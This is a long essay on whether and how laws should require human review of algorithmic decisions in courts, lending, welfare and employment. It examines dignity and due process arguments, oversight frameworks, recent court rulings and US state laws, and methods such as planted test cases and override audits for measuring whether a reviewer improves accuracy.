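Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) makes the best objection in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, arguing that role-reversibility serves further ends, which a legal system with AI judges might achieve in other ways. For example, a human judge who was exempt from the law might be careless about how harsh it was, or favour people like herself. Making her liable to the same law protects against that. An AI judge would need protections against its own faults, but these might not include liability to prison.

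Henderson and Brennan-Marquez can answer that mercy depends on one vulnerable person recognising another, and isn't just a protection against bad judges. This may conflict with Tasioulas's point that legal rules can themselves embody mercy, as when sentencing guidelines treat repentance as a ground for leniency. An algorithm could presumably apply such a guideline, but no accuracy figure could settle whether the offender had then received mercy or only a shorter sentence.

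The role-reversibility argument fits criminal juries well but most other human-review mandates rather badly. A bank isn't exercising the power of a democratic people when it turns down a loan. The bank's clerk could at least be refused a loan herself, but an official who decides asylum claims in her own country will never be an applicant there. The argument therefore gives little support to human review of asylum decisions, even though asylum seekers have more at stake than almost anyone else subject to algorithmic decisions.

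### A hearing that rarely changes the result

American proposals for regulating AI mostly concern checking systems before use and supervising them as a whole. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, want to add an individual right to contest a decision, modelled on due process. This constitutional principle requires the government to follow fair procedures, usually including notice and a chance to respond, before it takes away someone's liberty or property. Their examples extend beyond government to university admissions and loans.

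A right to contest can improve accuracy. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* notes that one person's challenge can expose an error that runs through the whole system. But due process doesn't depend entirely on such benefits. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), the US Supreme Court considered students whom Chicago schools had suspended without a proper hearing. The court took the hearing to be due whether or not it would have changed anything, and held that the students could recover damages for its absence even if the suspensions were justified, though in that case no more than one dollar.

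Opponents can cite another Supreme Court case. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide what procedures the government must provide by weighing the person's interest, the government's burden, the risk of a wrong decision and the likely value of further safeguards in reducing that risk. This test looks rather like a rule requiring human review only where it measurably helps. If officials could show that human hearings almost never corrected the software, they would have a good argument for shorter or simpler hearings.

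A defender of hearings can reply that *Mathews* concerned when a hearing must take place and how elaborate it must be. The court let the government stop a man's disability payments without a full hearing beforehand, but he could still get one afterwards. So evidence about accuracy can justify delaying or simplifying a hearing without justifying its removal. A hearing may still count as one if it rarely changes the result, but it must be able to change the result rather than just collect complaints.

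None of this shows that a human must conduct the hearing. An AI system could read the applicant's letter about her three months in hospital and reconsider her score, perhaps more patiently than the clerk. To justify requiring a human, Kaminski and Urban's argument must be combined with one of the others. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* offers one. Deciding someone's fate implies a position above them, so leaving the decision to a machine may suggest, at least to some people, that machines rank above humans. A right to opt out of automation, or to challenge the result before a person, would remove that suggestion. This seems more persuasive for a prison sentence than for a parking fine, since probably few drivers ticketed by a speed camera feel that it ranks above them.

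### Powers a society may refuse to hand over

On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told a meeting organised by the Vatican's academy on bioethics that certain decisions must never be delegated. He warned that a person put on a list of suspects or into a border-control database may be reduced to a piece of data (Leo XIV, 2026, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*). He said decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" (English wording from Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). He also urged states to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

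This partly repeats the dignity argument, but Leo also said that AI's future depends on human choices and that people have a responsibility to reject some uses of it. A society might decide that only people should judge and punish, much as it might refuse to hand policing to a private company even if the company caught more burglars.

A month later, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, made a more limited claim. He told Parliament's Liaison Committee that humans must always keep control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He was worried about AI that improves itself with little or no human direction. He proposed international guardrails, including that people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. That is an argument for monitoring and off switches. A bank could meet this requirement without having a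 clerk review every file, and that review might not be enough if nobody at the bank could stop the model.

The strongest reason for collective control is that a society could lose something important even if every individual decision got better. Tasioulas describes how this might happen in the courts. Judges develop their skill by deciding real cases, and discussing hypothetical ones may not replace that experience. If AI took over the cases, fewer people would be able to tell whether it was deciding them well. Democratic control over the law would then weaken, even if the number of wrong decisions fell every year.

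But a parliament that votes for automation is also exercising control, as British legislators did in 2025 when they relaxed the restrictions on fully automated decisions. If the principle is that citizens should decide which powers to hand over, it doesn't by itself rule out handing some over.

The best reply is that some of these choices are hard to reverse. Once the officials who knew how to assess a disability claim have retired, a later parliament may be unable to go back. But this doesn't particularly support requiring human review, because a clerk who reads a score and signs gets little practice in judging loans. An agency would better preserve the skill by having staff decide a random share of cases without seeing the model's answer. It could also switch the software off for a week to see whether the office still worked. So other tests would detect part of the loss, even though error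 rates would not.

### Every case, or only on request

Kaminski and Urban's argument supports a human hearing for people who ask for one. The jury, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example, works similarly. Most American criminal convictions follow guilty pleas, as Eric Loomis's did, and no jury hears those cases. Tasioulas goes further and wants a human judge to make the original decision, but he is writing about courts, where somebody has already brought a dispute. Most loan applicants whom the model approves have no dispute with the bank.

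If people get a review only when they ask for one, those with the strongest complaints may be too ill or frightened to ask, or unaware that they can. The problem is worse in Leo's example of the list of suspects, because a person on a secret list can't contest an entry she doesn't know about. Where the authorities can't tell people about a decision, or the harm would be done before any appeal, a right to ask for review is nearly worthless and the case for reviewing every decision is much stronger.

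Harmless and beneficial decisions are easier to justify leaving to software. Nobody is condemned when an insurer's software approves an operation, and California's law on insurance denials leaves companies free to automate approvals. But when university places are limited, software that admits one student may use up a place that another wanted, so the rejected student also has an interest in the decision. Of the four arguments, only collective control clearly applies to beneficial decisions too, because officials can also lose their skills by leaving approvals to a machine.

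Now suppose the reviewer has ten seconds for each file, too little time to read and weigh the letter about the hospital. If she signs the refusal and the bank then sends the applicant reasons, those reasons did not produce the decision. Tasioulas objects to AI judges for this reason, and a human signature doesn't remove the objection. Role-reversal is still possible in principle, since she is as likely to need a loan as any other clerk, but she has no time to imagine herself as the applicant. Nor has the applicant had a hearing. The arrangement also fails to meet Leo's demand for "effective" and "informed" oversight.

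Anyone who wants review for these reasons should therefore object to rubber-stamping more strongly than someone who cares only about accuracy. A clerk who signs off on every decision the model makes doesn't change its accuracy, and costs the bank only her salary. But an applicant with a claim to a human decision doesn't get one, even though her signature makes it look as if a person decided.

### The people harmed by the extra errors

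Suppose an agency handles 10,000 disability claims a year, and software alone would refuse 300 people who are legally entitled to the money. The agency instead has officials review every case carefully, with plenty of time. The officials correct 50 of those refusals, but they also refuse 150 entitled people whom the software would have approved. With review, the agency wrongly refuses 400 people a year, 100 more than the software alone would.

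Those people have rights too, and the 150 have a grievance they can find in their own files, which show that a human overrode the software's decision in their favor. It would be strange to tell them the agency did this out of respect for their dignity. Huq's proposed right to a well-calibrated machine decision would put them first. Tasioulas also considers them, since he allows that gains in correct decisions may outweigh the value of a human judge, but he doesn't say how many errors would have to be avoided.

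Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply more firmly that some procedures are due regardless of their effect on accuracy. Courts seat juries without requiring proof that they are more accurate than judges. If a study found that judges sitting alone made slightly fewer mistakes, many people would still want to keep the jury, and their view would be coherent. They would think that a defendant facing prison is entitled to be judged by her fellow citizens, and that this justifies a somewhat higher error rate.

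The jury comparison supports less than it seems to. Legislatures generally reserve juries for more serious charges. The prosecution must also prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so the rules are meant to make most jury mistakes go against the state, by letting guilty people go free. In the disability example, the extra mistakes go against the claimants, the people the review is supposed to honour.

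The agency could copy that feature of the jury trial. The software would decide first, and everyone it refused would have a right to a proper hearing before an official who could grant the claim. The official would never see the approved claims, so she couldn't refuse any of the 150. If 120 of the 300 claimants wrongly refused by the software asked for a hearing and half of them won, wrongful refusals would fall from 300 to 240. She would also grant some claims that don't qualify, at some cost to the taxpayer. But every refused claimant who wanted a human decision would get one, and no qualified claimant would be worse off than with the software alone.

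This solution doesn't work when a mistake in either direction can seriously harm someone. If a judge releases a dangerous defendant whom the software would have detained, the defendant may hurt someone else. In child protection, a caseworker can do grave harm by removing a child or by leaving one at home. In such cases, a defender of compulsory review has to say openly how many additional victims they would accept to keep it. If the number is small and the decision is as grave as imprisonment, it seems defensible to answer that people are entitled to human judgment, but that answer becomes much less defensible as the number rises.

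Another question is whether people may decline the protection. If the loan applicant knew that the clerks' review made the bank's decisions less accurate overall, she might well prefer the model alone. Her dignity alone can't justify forcing the clerk on her, since that overrides a reasonable choice of hers. But a bank could abuse a right to opt out by making it a condition of a cheaper loan or hiding it in the terms. And if the reason for review is collective control, the choice isn't only hers. Similarly, a defendant in an American federal court who wants to be tried by a judge instead of a jury needs the consent of the prosecution and the approval of the court.

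## How to tell real review from a signature

A clerk who has ten seconds per file satisfies neither the people who want accuracy nor the people who want a human decision. Supporters of the third position would therefore regulate the reviewer's role, her working conditions and the organisation around her. They would keep a person in the process without requiring proof that she improves the results.

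### Nine jobs for one person

Three American law professors, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, developed this position in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They think lawmakers tend to notice that algorithms do something badly, assume that people do it well, and add a person. They call this the MABA-MABA trap, after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The trap is that a person and a machine working together have problems that neither has alone. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, quotes their warning of "the worst of both worlds". For example, a slow human can hold up a fast algorithm while human bias makes its results less consistent.

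They propose deciding first what the human is for, and regulating the human and the machine as one system. Accuracy figures could establish whether someone is doing the job in only a few of the nine roles they describe.

| Role | What the human is there to do | Could accuracy figures judge it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias and outputs that don't suit the case | Yes, though bias needs its own measure |
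| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down when it fails | Partly, through drills and past failures |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision legitimate | No |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the people affected | No |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision | No |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk, or represent human values | No |
| Friction | Slow the process down | No |
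| Warm body | Keep a person in work | No |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Partly, if this brings in facts the system lacked |

Most mandates don't specify which of these roles the reviewer should fill, and the choice affects how the bank should organise the work. A clerk in a corrective role should probably spend her day on the files where the model is least certain, but one who is there to give applicants a hearing should spend it with the people who want one, however certain the model is. Under an evidence-conditional rule, a regulator who tested the clerk's corrections might remove someone whose main job was to shut the model down in a crisis. Having to name the role would also be awkward for some defenders of mandates, because many reviewers may now be stand-ins, and a legislature would hardly choose to write that role into a statute.

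### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take reducing risk as the main purpose of review and ask what a person would need to achieve it. They arrive at four conditions:

- Causal power, meaning that the reviewer can really change the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives her none.
- Epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it.
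- Self-control, meaning that she can decide on a course of action and carry it out. She loses it if the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk.

They argue that the first three together make a person morally responsible, so an effective reviewer is a morally responsible one with the right intentions. A bank that gives its clerk too little time or information therefore makes her both less useful and less to blame when a bad decision goes out under her name.

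The EDPS uses the same four conditions and lists twelve assumptions that it considers mistaken. Two are about the software: that it will meet only the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. Seven are about people and software working together:

- automation doesn't influence human judgment;
- a decision isn't automated if a human supervises it;
- the human has the authority to decide;
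- humans and machines do better together;
- the human has workable means of overriding the system;
- explanations improve oversight;
- oversight can make up for a defective system.

The last three are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it, and have fitting intentions.

Poland's employment service shows how several of these can fail at once. Between 2014 and 2019 it used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the category, but according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An inspector who read only the formal rules would have concluded that the advisers had causal power.

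Intentions are harder to inspect, but an employer can influence them. Robodebt, an Australian scheme, sent welfare recipients automated debt notices between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many went out without proper review. The EDPS blames performance targets, since management wanted volume. It also cites an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Giving such people more time and authority might only help them serve the company better.

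Most of the EDPS's remedies concern how reviewers are managed. Reviewers should have stable contracts and enough time, and employers shouldn't punish them for overriding the system. Their training should include cases where the system failed, because seeing failures firsthand can reduce automation bias. Where time allows, they might record their own decision before seeing the machine's. For grave decisions, a second person could judge the case without knowing what the first one thought.

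### What European courts have looked for

Ben Wagner, a scholar of technology policy, coined the term "quasi-automation" in 2019 for processes in which people only rubber-stamp a machine's decisions. In 2023 two European courts dealt with versions of this problem.

The SCHUFA case (C-634/21) began when a German bank refused someone a loan because of a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA cited trade secrecy and gave only a general outline. It argued that it supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The German court found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The EU's Court of Justice then ruled that the score itself counts as the decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the agency would escape the rules on automated decisions because it didn't decide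 on the loan, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't produced.

This test depends on how the bank uses the score, regardless of who signs the letter. But the court didn't set a threshold for "strongly", and a high rate of agreement could also mean that the clerks have noticed the score is good.

Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers it suspected of fraud, and said that employees on a specialist team had made the decisions. A lower court accepted this, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did not. It treated the employees' involvement as little more than symbolic because Uber hadn't shown what they knew, how they were qualified or what real influence they had on the result. In a companion case, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain automated decisions such as deductions from drivers' pay.

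The Dutch regulator later fined Uber after 171 French drivers complained, according to the EDPB. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, a consultancy's article (Hennis, 2026), reports that Uber maintains people are involved in these decisions today. If drivers dispute that, a court may have to ask the Amsterdam questions again.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's rules include a burden of proof. Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026). The law replaces the state's earlier AI act and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies that use automated tools for decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other important matters must give notice and explain unfavourable results.

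These duties apply only if the tool "materially influences" the decision. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules*, explains that this means the tool is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Employers therefore have a reason to say that a human decided. CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, asked for a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law when a human keeps full authority over the decision.

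The attorney general instead chose to presume that the tool had a material influence on the decision. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the rules adopted in November. The presumption applies if a tool produces "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person and the employer looks at it before or during the decision. In the rules' example, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the score, but she can probably rebut it with evidence of her own review. She can't rebut it if she hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

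The evidence that counts closely matches the first three of Sterz and colleagues' conditions. The manager should have independently reviewed substantial information besides the output, with reasonable time, the authority to conduct her own review and knowledge of the subject. Evidence that the employer has decided against the tool's output also counts. According to the law firm Ogletree, one of two drafts from August would have let an employer rebut the presumption by recording a judgment before seeing the output. Such a record would have been harder to fake than a note written afterwards.

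The Colorado General Assembly's statute has a gap, though, because it excludes tools that only "summarize, organize, or present information for human review" without producing a score, ranking or recommendation. A CV summary that leaves out the candidate's best job can influence a recruiter just as much.

Rejected candidates can also ask for a human review. The employer must finish it within 45 days, and AI "may not assist" in it. This gives candidates something like the hearing on request that Kaminski and Urban wanted. But nobody can rely on the law yet. Staney reports that the rules weren't final in early December and that a court has suspended enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and employers get 60 days to correct a violation.

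### California's duty to corroborate

One of California's two tests is in its privacy regulations on automated decisions, which also take effect on 1 January 2027 and apply where a system decides without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan, involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A company can therefore avoid these rules by ensuring that its reviewers meet all three conditions. The law firm Littler doubts that this is practical when software ranks thousands of applicants for a few vacancies, which is where a person is least likely to have looked at a rejected application.

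The second test is in SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which applies from 1 July 2027. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), which draws on law firms' analyses of the bill, reports that employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer who "primarily relies" on one must have a human reviewer corroborate its output with supporting information, such as personnel records, work samples or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

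Amazon's dismissals show why a power to override might not have been enough. The company dismissed roughly 300 full-time workers for inefficiency in about a year at a Baltimore warehouse with some 2,500. In 2018, a lawyer for Amazon wrote that its system generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity without supervisors' input. When this drew criticism, Amazon replied that supervisors could override the process. But with only a power to override, a dismissal goes ahead if the supervisor does nothing, whereas SB 947 bars the employer from using the output unless someone finds corroboration.

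Like an official who can only overturn refusals, this reviewer can't leave the worker worse off than the machine alone would. She is more likely to err by looking only for evidence that agrees with the machine, because her job under the law is to corroborate its output. The penalties are also small, at most $500 per violation, and workers can't sue.

### Why overrides are weak evidence

Colorado counts decisions against the tool's output in the employer's favour, and Hennis similarly advises companies that reviewers should disagree with the system often enough to prove that they can. A reviewer who has never disagreed in five years probably isn't reviewing, but the number of overrides is a poor guide to whether they were correct. The bank's clerks overrode the model 60 times in a thousand, which would look good in Colorado, even though they replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 45 of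 those cases.

A low override rate is ambiguous too. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed the system's recommendation 95 percent of the time. The EDPS rightly thinks this raises questions about whether the officers were exercising independent judgment. But if the system were right 95 percent of the time, perfect officers would also follow it 95 percent of the time. And if a regulator rewarded overrides for their own sake, a company could meet the target by telling its recruiters to reject the system's first choice occasionally.

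### Making the organisation answer

Alexander's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (May 2026) reported that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) had suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important than having a human in the loop. The FSB coordinates financial regulation among major economies. In June it consulted on twelve "sound practices" for AI, addressed to senior managers, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026).

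In banking, there is a good argument for holding the executive who approves a model responsible for its decisions. She sets the score below which the bank refuses applicants and decides when to withdraw the model, so she affects far more applicants than any clerk does. British regulators already require banks to make named senior managers responsible for parts of the business, and can penalise those who fail to take reasonable steps. An executive who might lose her career over a bad model has a strong motive to find out how often it is wrong.

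But the executive's duty is to the regulator. The applicant who spent three months in hospital can't put her case to the executive, who has only what Tasioulas calls a diffuse responsibility to her. A bank could comply with such a rule without anyone reviewing individual loans, so the rule fills only some of the nine roles.

Johann Laux, who criticised the AI Act in his work with Ruschemeier on automation bias, is more suspicious of overseers. In a proposal that the EDPS summarises, he would design institutions on the assumption that overseers may be biased, mistaken or self-interested. Organisations would have to justify using a system, limit overseers' terms and powers, have several people decide together, and let those affected go to court. They would also have to publish test results showing how well their oversight works, which makes his proposal similar to Walter's and Green's.

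### Good conditions and bad results

The main objection to the third position is that a reviewer can have everything it recommends and still do no good. The bank could give its clerks an hour per file, a week of training and complete freedom to disagree, and they might still overrule correct scores for poor reasons. Sterz and colleagues themselves report that the benefits of training reviewers and of showing them the system's confidence seem inconsistent. If a regulator certified those clerks, the bank would have better evidence that its review was real, but not that it helped applicants.

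Supporters can answer that inspectors can often check reviewers' working conditions even when nobody can measure outcomes. An inspector can find out in an afternoon how many files a clerk handles per hour and whether her manager punishes overrides. But a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and a firm that hires 20 people a year has too few cases for useful statistics. People may also disagree about what the right prison sentence or custody decision was. Some conditions matter regardless of accuracy, because a reviewer who has no time to listen can't give an applicant a hearing.

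But an inspector can't see all four conditions. Epistemic access, as Sterz and colleagues define it, requires the reviewer to know enough to achieve her objectives. A clerk who knows that the model is wrong in a tenth of cases, but can't tell which ones, doesn't have it, and an inspector could learn this only from her decisions, not from her training certificate. The EDPS defines "effective" oversight as having a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, so a regulator who applied its definition would also have to look at results eventually.

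Inspection is therefore better at exposing false review than at proving that review is useful. If the clerk has ten seconds per file or no power to change the answer, it's clear without a trial that she isn't correcting much. But we still don't know whether she helps when she has an hour and full authority.

### Checklists and tests

Regulators will have to tell real review from a signature when they enforce Article 14 of the AI Act. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check. With a checklist, an auditor would confirm, for example, that the reviewer has been told about automation bias and adequately trained, and that there is a stop button. With an empirical test, researchers would watch reviewers at work for a set period and record whether they noticed bad outputs and corrected them accurately.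 They could also test which way of organising the review works best.

Checklists are cheap, and a small company can understand what they require. But an auditor could keep adding items, from the reviewer's skills to the maximum length of her shift, without learning whether she catches anything. Empirical tests can show whether she does, but they cost much more and need people who know how to run them. The results may not carry over from one workplace to another, and it isn't clear how often to repeat the tests when the software or staff change. Some outcomes are also hard to score, because fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. Yet Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant", and a company could always explain afterwards why its arrangement had been the best possible.

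They suggest combining the two, for instance by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives unclear results. That would save money, but it might mean testing the wrong arrangements. The bank with well-trained clerks and generous deadlines would clearly pass the checklist, so nobody would discover the 45 good decisions its clerks spoiled. It would make more sense to use the checklist to reject obvious shams, then test the arrangements that pass, starting where a company makes many decisions or a mistake does serious harm.

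Threat Image Projection, an airport security routine that the EDPS recommends as a model, inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and tells the screener at once whether she caught them. This keeps her alert and lets her employer measure her catch rate. A bank could slip some deliberately wrong scores into a clerk's queue, as long as it corrected them before any applicant was affected. It would also have to count how often the clerk overruled correct scores.

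## Can a reviewer's added value be measured?

A bank could use planted scores and a count of wrong overrides to work out whether a clerk's review makes decisions more accurate. But it may still not know whether the review is worth having, because the arithmetic used so far gives every mistake the same weight and leaves out the cost of her time.

### What one review is worth

Suppose an AI makes yes-or-no decisions and gets a share *e* of them wrong. The reviewer's catch rate is *c*, and her false override rate is *f*. Each error she corrects avoids a loss of *L1*, the harm an AI error does if nobody fixes it. Each correct answer she spoils causes a loss of *L2*. Reviewing a case costs *k*, whatever she decides. On average:

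*value of review per case = (e × c × L1) − ((1 − e) × f × L2) − k*

If an AI decides 10,000 cases and gets 5 percent of them wrong, it makes 500 errors. A reviewer who catches 40 percent of those errors fixes 200. If she also wrongly overrides 3 percent of the AI's 9,500 correct decisions, she introduces 285 new errors, so her review adds 85 errors overall.

If both kinds of error are equally bad and her time costs nothing, she breaks even, by the same arithmetic, when *f* is about 2.1 percent. With a better model that errs in 1 percent of cases, she breaks even at about 0.4 percent.

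The result changes if an AI error is ten times as bad as one the reviewer introduces. This might be the case if the AI's errors were missed cancers and the doctor's were extra scans for healthy patients. The table gives harm in units of *L2* and leaves out the cost of review.

| AI's error rate | Errors fixed | Errors introduced | Net benefit, errors equally bad | Net benefit, AI errors ten times as bad |
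|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 200 | 285 | −85 | +1,715 |
| 1 percent | 40 | 297 | −257 | +103 |

Ignoring the cost of review, a reviewer is worthwhile with the weaker model if an AI error is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a reviewer's error. With the better model, an AI error has to be more than 7.4 times as bad. Better AI therefore makes review harder to justify on accuracy, even for someone who thinks the AI's mistakes are much worse. Two officials who accept the same measurements can still disagree about whether to keep the reviewer if they weigh the errors differently.

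The weights should depend on the kind of mistake, not on who made it. A missed cancer is as serious when the AI found it and the doctor dismissed the finding as when the AI missed it. If 30 of the doctor's 285 mistakes with the weaker model were cancers dismissed this way, the net benefit would fall from 1,715 to 1,445. The calculation should therefore use separate catch and false override rates for missed cancers and false alarms.

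### Which cases reach the reviewer

The formula uses the AI's error rate among the cases the reviewer sees. Suppose the AI can identify the 1,000 cases it is least sure about, and these contain 300 of its 500 errors. If the reviewer sees only those cases, and corrects errors and spoils correct decisions at the same rates as before, she fixes 120 errors and introduces 21. That is a net reduction of 99 errors, and her employer pays for a tenth as many reviews. She might wrongly override more often on difficult cases, but she would still reduce errors overall unless she spoiled about 17 percent of the correct decisions. So reviewers could fail a test of whether they help when a law requires them to review every decision, but pass it if they saw only the doubtful cases.

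This depends on the software recognising its own doubtful cases, and systems with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how well they do so. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents that audited patient records. Two of them were 72.8 and 72.5 percent accurate on their own. To reach 76 percent, one needed human review of 39.2 percent of its cases and the other 29.6 percent. The researchers specified the reviewer's effect on the results instead of observing real reviewers, so the figures are better evidence about the agents than about the reviewers.

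An organisation's technical choices can also change how much review takes place. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) set up one language model in eight reasonable ways to sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into policy topics. All eight were between 68 and 71 percent accurate. But when Yorke applied the same confidence threshold to each, the share of answers flagged for human review ranged from 0.9 to 41.0 percent.

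### Trials that compare people with AI

The most complete test is a trial that compares humans alone, AI alone, and humans with AI advice. The AI-alone arm doesn't require anyone to obey the AI, because researchers can record what it would have decided while people handle the cases as usual. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) describes how Ben-Michael and colleagues compared all three using a trial that randomised only whether a judge saw an algorithm's advice.

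Wang and Baiocchi also reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them in medicine. Such trials randomise whether people get help from an algorithm, so by themselves they measure only assistance gain. To measure what a reviewer adds to the AI, researchers must also score the AI's own decisions on the same cases.

A more direct approach is to randomise the review. The bank could send a randomly chosen half of its files to a clerk and let the model decide the rest. The difference in results between the two groups would be the clerk's added value, including effects that nobody thought to measure separately, such as delay. But a law that requires review of every case also forbids this experiment, unless the legislature makes an exception. The bank would also need roughly 11,000 files in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference in the first example, where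 the error rate is 5 percent without the reviewer and 5.85 percent with her.

The bank could learn the same thing from far fewer cases by studying her overrides. When she accepts the model's answer, she doesn't change the decision, so only the 485 cases she overrode affect her added value. If the bank could establish the right answer in those cases, it would find 200 good overrides and 285 bad ones, a gap much too large to be due to chance. It would need a reliable record of what the model recommended before she acted, as well as the right answers, which are often the hardest part to get.

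### Whether experts know something the software doesn't

Doctors often defend review by saying that they notice things the software can't. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to test this. The test pairs past cases that are identical in all the information the algorithm receives, then swaps the expert's decisions within each pair on paper. If the expert had nothing more to go on than the algorithm, swapping her decisions should improve the results about as often as it worsens them. If swapping nearly always makes the results worse, she must have known something that wasn't in the data.

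One study tested whether doctors add information to a standard risk score when deciding which emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract to admit. The score is calculated from nine facts, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. From 3,617 patients, the study formed 1,000 pairs who matched on all nine. Swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have made the results worse in 42 pairs and better in only two. It would have made no difference in the rest, for example because the doctors had admitted both patients. The doctors clearly had information that the score lacked. They may have asked about blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and are not part of the score.

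Yet the doctors' decisions were correct only 55 percent of the time. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been correct 60 percent of the time. That rule would have admitted 98 percent of the patients who turned out to need admission, while the doctors admitted 99 percent. So a reviewer can know something useful and still decide less accurately than the algorithm. In that case, it may be better to add her information to the score than to let her overrule the score.

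*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) applies a similar test to the records of American college advisers. It examines whether which students the advisers chose to help was related to later grades and persistence in college in ways that the data available to an algorithm couldn't explain. Passing that test is necessary for showing expertise but doesn't prove it, because an adviser may know which students are struggling without being able to help them.

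Extra knowledge is also useless if it never changes a decision. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, make this objection to audits like the one by Alur and colleagues. Suppose missing a disease is five times as bad as treating a healthy person. The hospital should then treat anyone whose chance of having the disease is above one in six. If the model estimates the chance at 30 percent and a radiologist's opinion raises it to 60 percent, she has improved the prediction considerably, but the patient would have been treated anyway.

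Shah and colleagues combined an AI model's readings of 500 chest X-rays with five radiologists' opinions on five conditions, which gave 25 pairings of a radiologist with a condition. When they weighted false alarms and missed diseases equally, in all 25 pairings the radiologist's opinion tended to be worth most in the cases where it improved the prediction. When they used the same X-rays and radiologists but counted a false alarm as five times as bad as a missed disease, the radiologist's opinion had no estimated value in 18 of the 25.

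These estimates assume that someone combines the radiologist's opinion with the model's in the best possible way, so the estimated value of her opinion can't fall below zero. But a mandate usually lets her override the model, and her overrides can make decisions worse. So neither test can replace a count of good and bad overrides.

### What planted cases can measure

When the right answers to real cases are unknown, testers can plant cases whose answers they have chosen. Airports have done this on a large scale with Threat Image Projection, which inserts images of threats into X-ray scans of bags. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million results from a European airport, where 728 screeners saw planted images in about 3 percent of bags over four years.

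About 100 planted images per screener were enough for a reasonably consistent score, provided the images were difficult enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. The scores also predicted how well screeners caught real banned items that people tried to smuggle past them. Buser and colleagues recommend a higher standard of reliability if the score can affect someone's job. By the formula they use, that would take between 170 and 390 images. A bank that planted wrong scores in 3 percent of its files would need a clerk to handle at least 5,700 files before judging her on the results.

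The airport recorded only whether screeners found the planted items, so it measured their catch rate but not their false alarms. Some systems insert complete images of bags, which can include bags known to be harmless. A bank could similarly plant some correct scores alongside the wrong ones. The planted cases also have to look real, because a clerk who learned to recognise them could get every one right and still miss the model's real mistakes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked screeners about inserted images in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, and the screeners considered many of them unrealistic.

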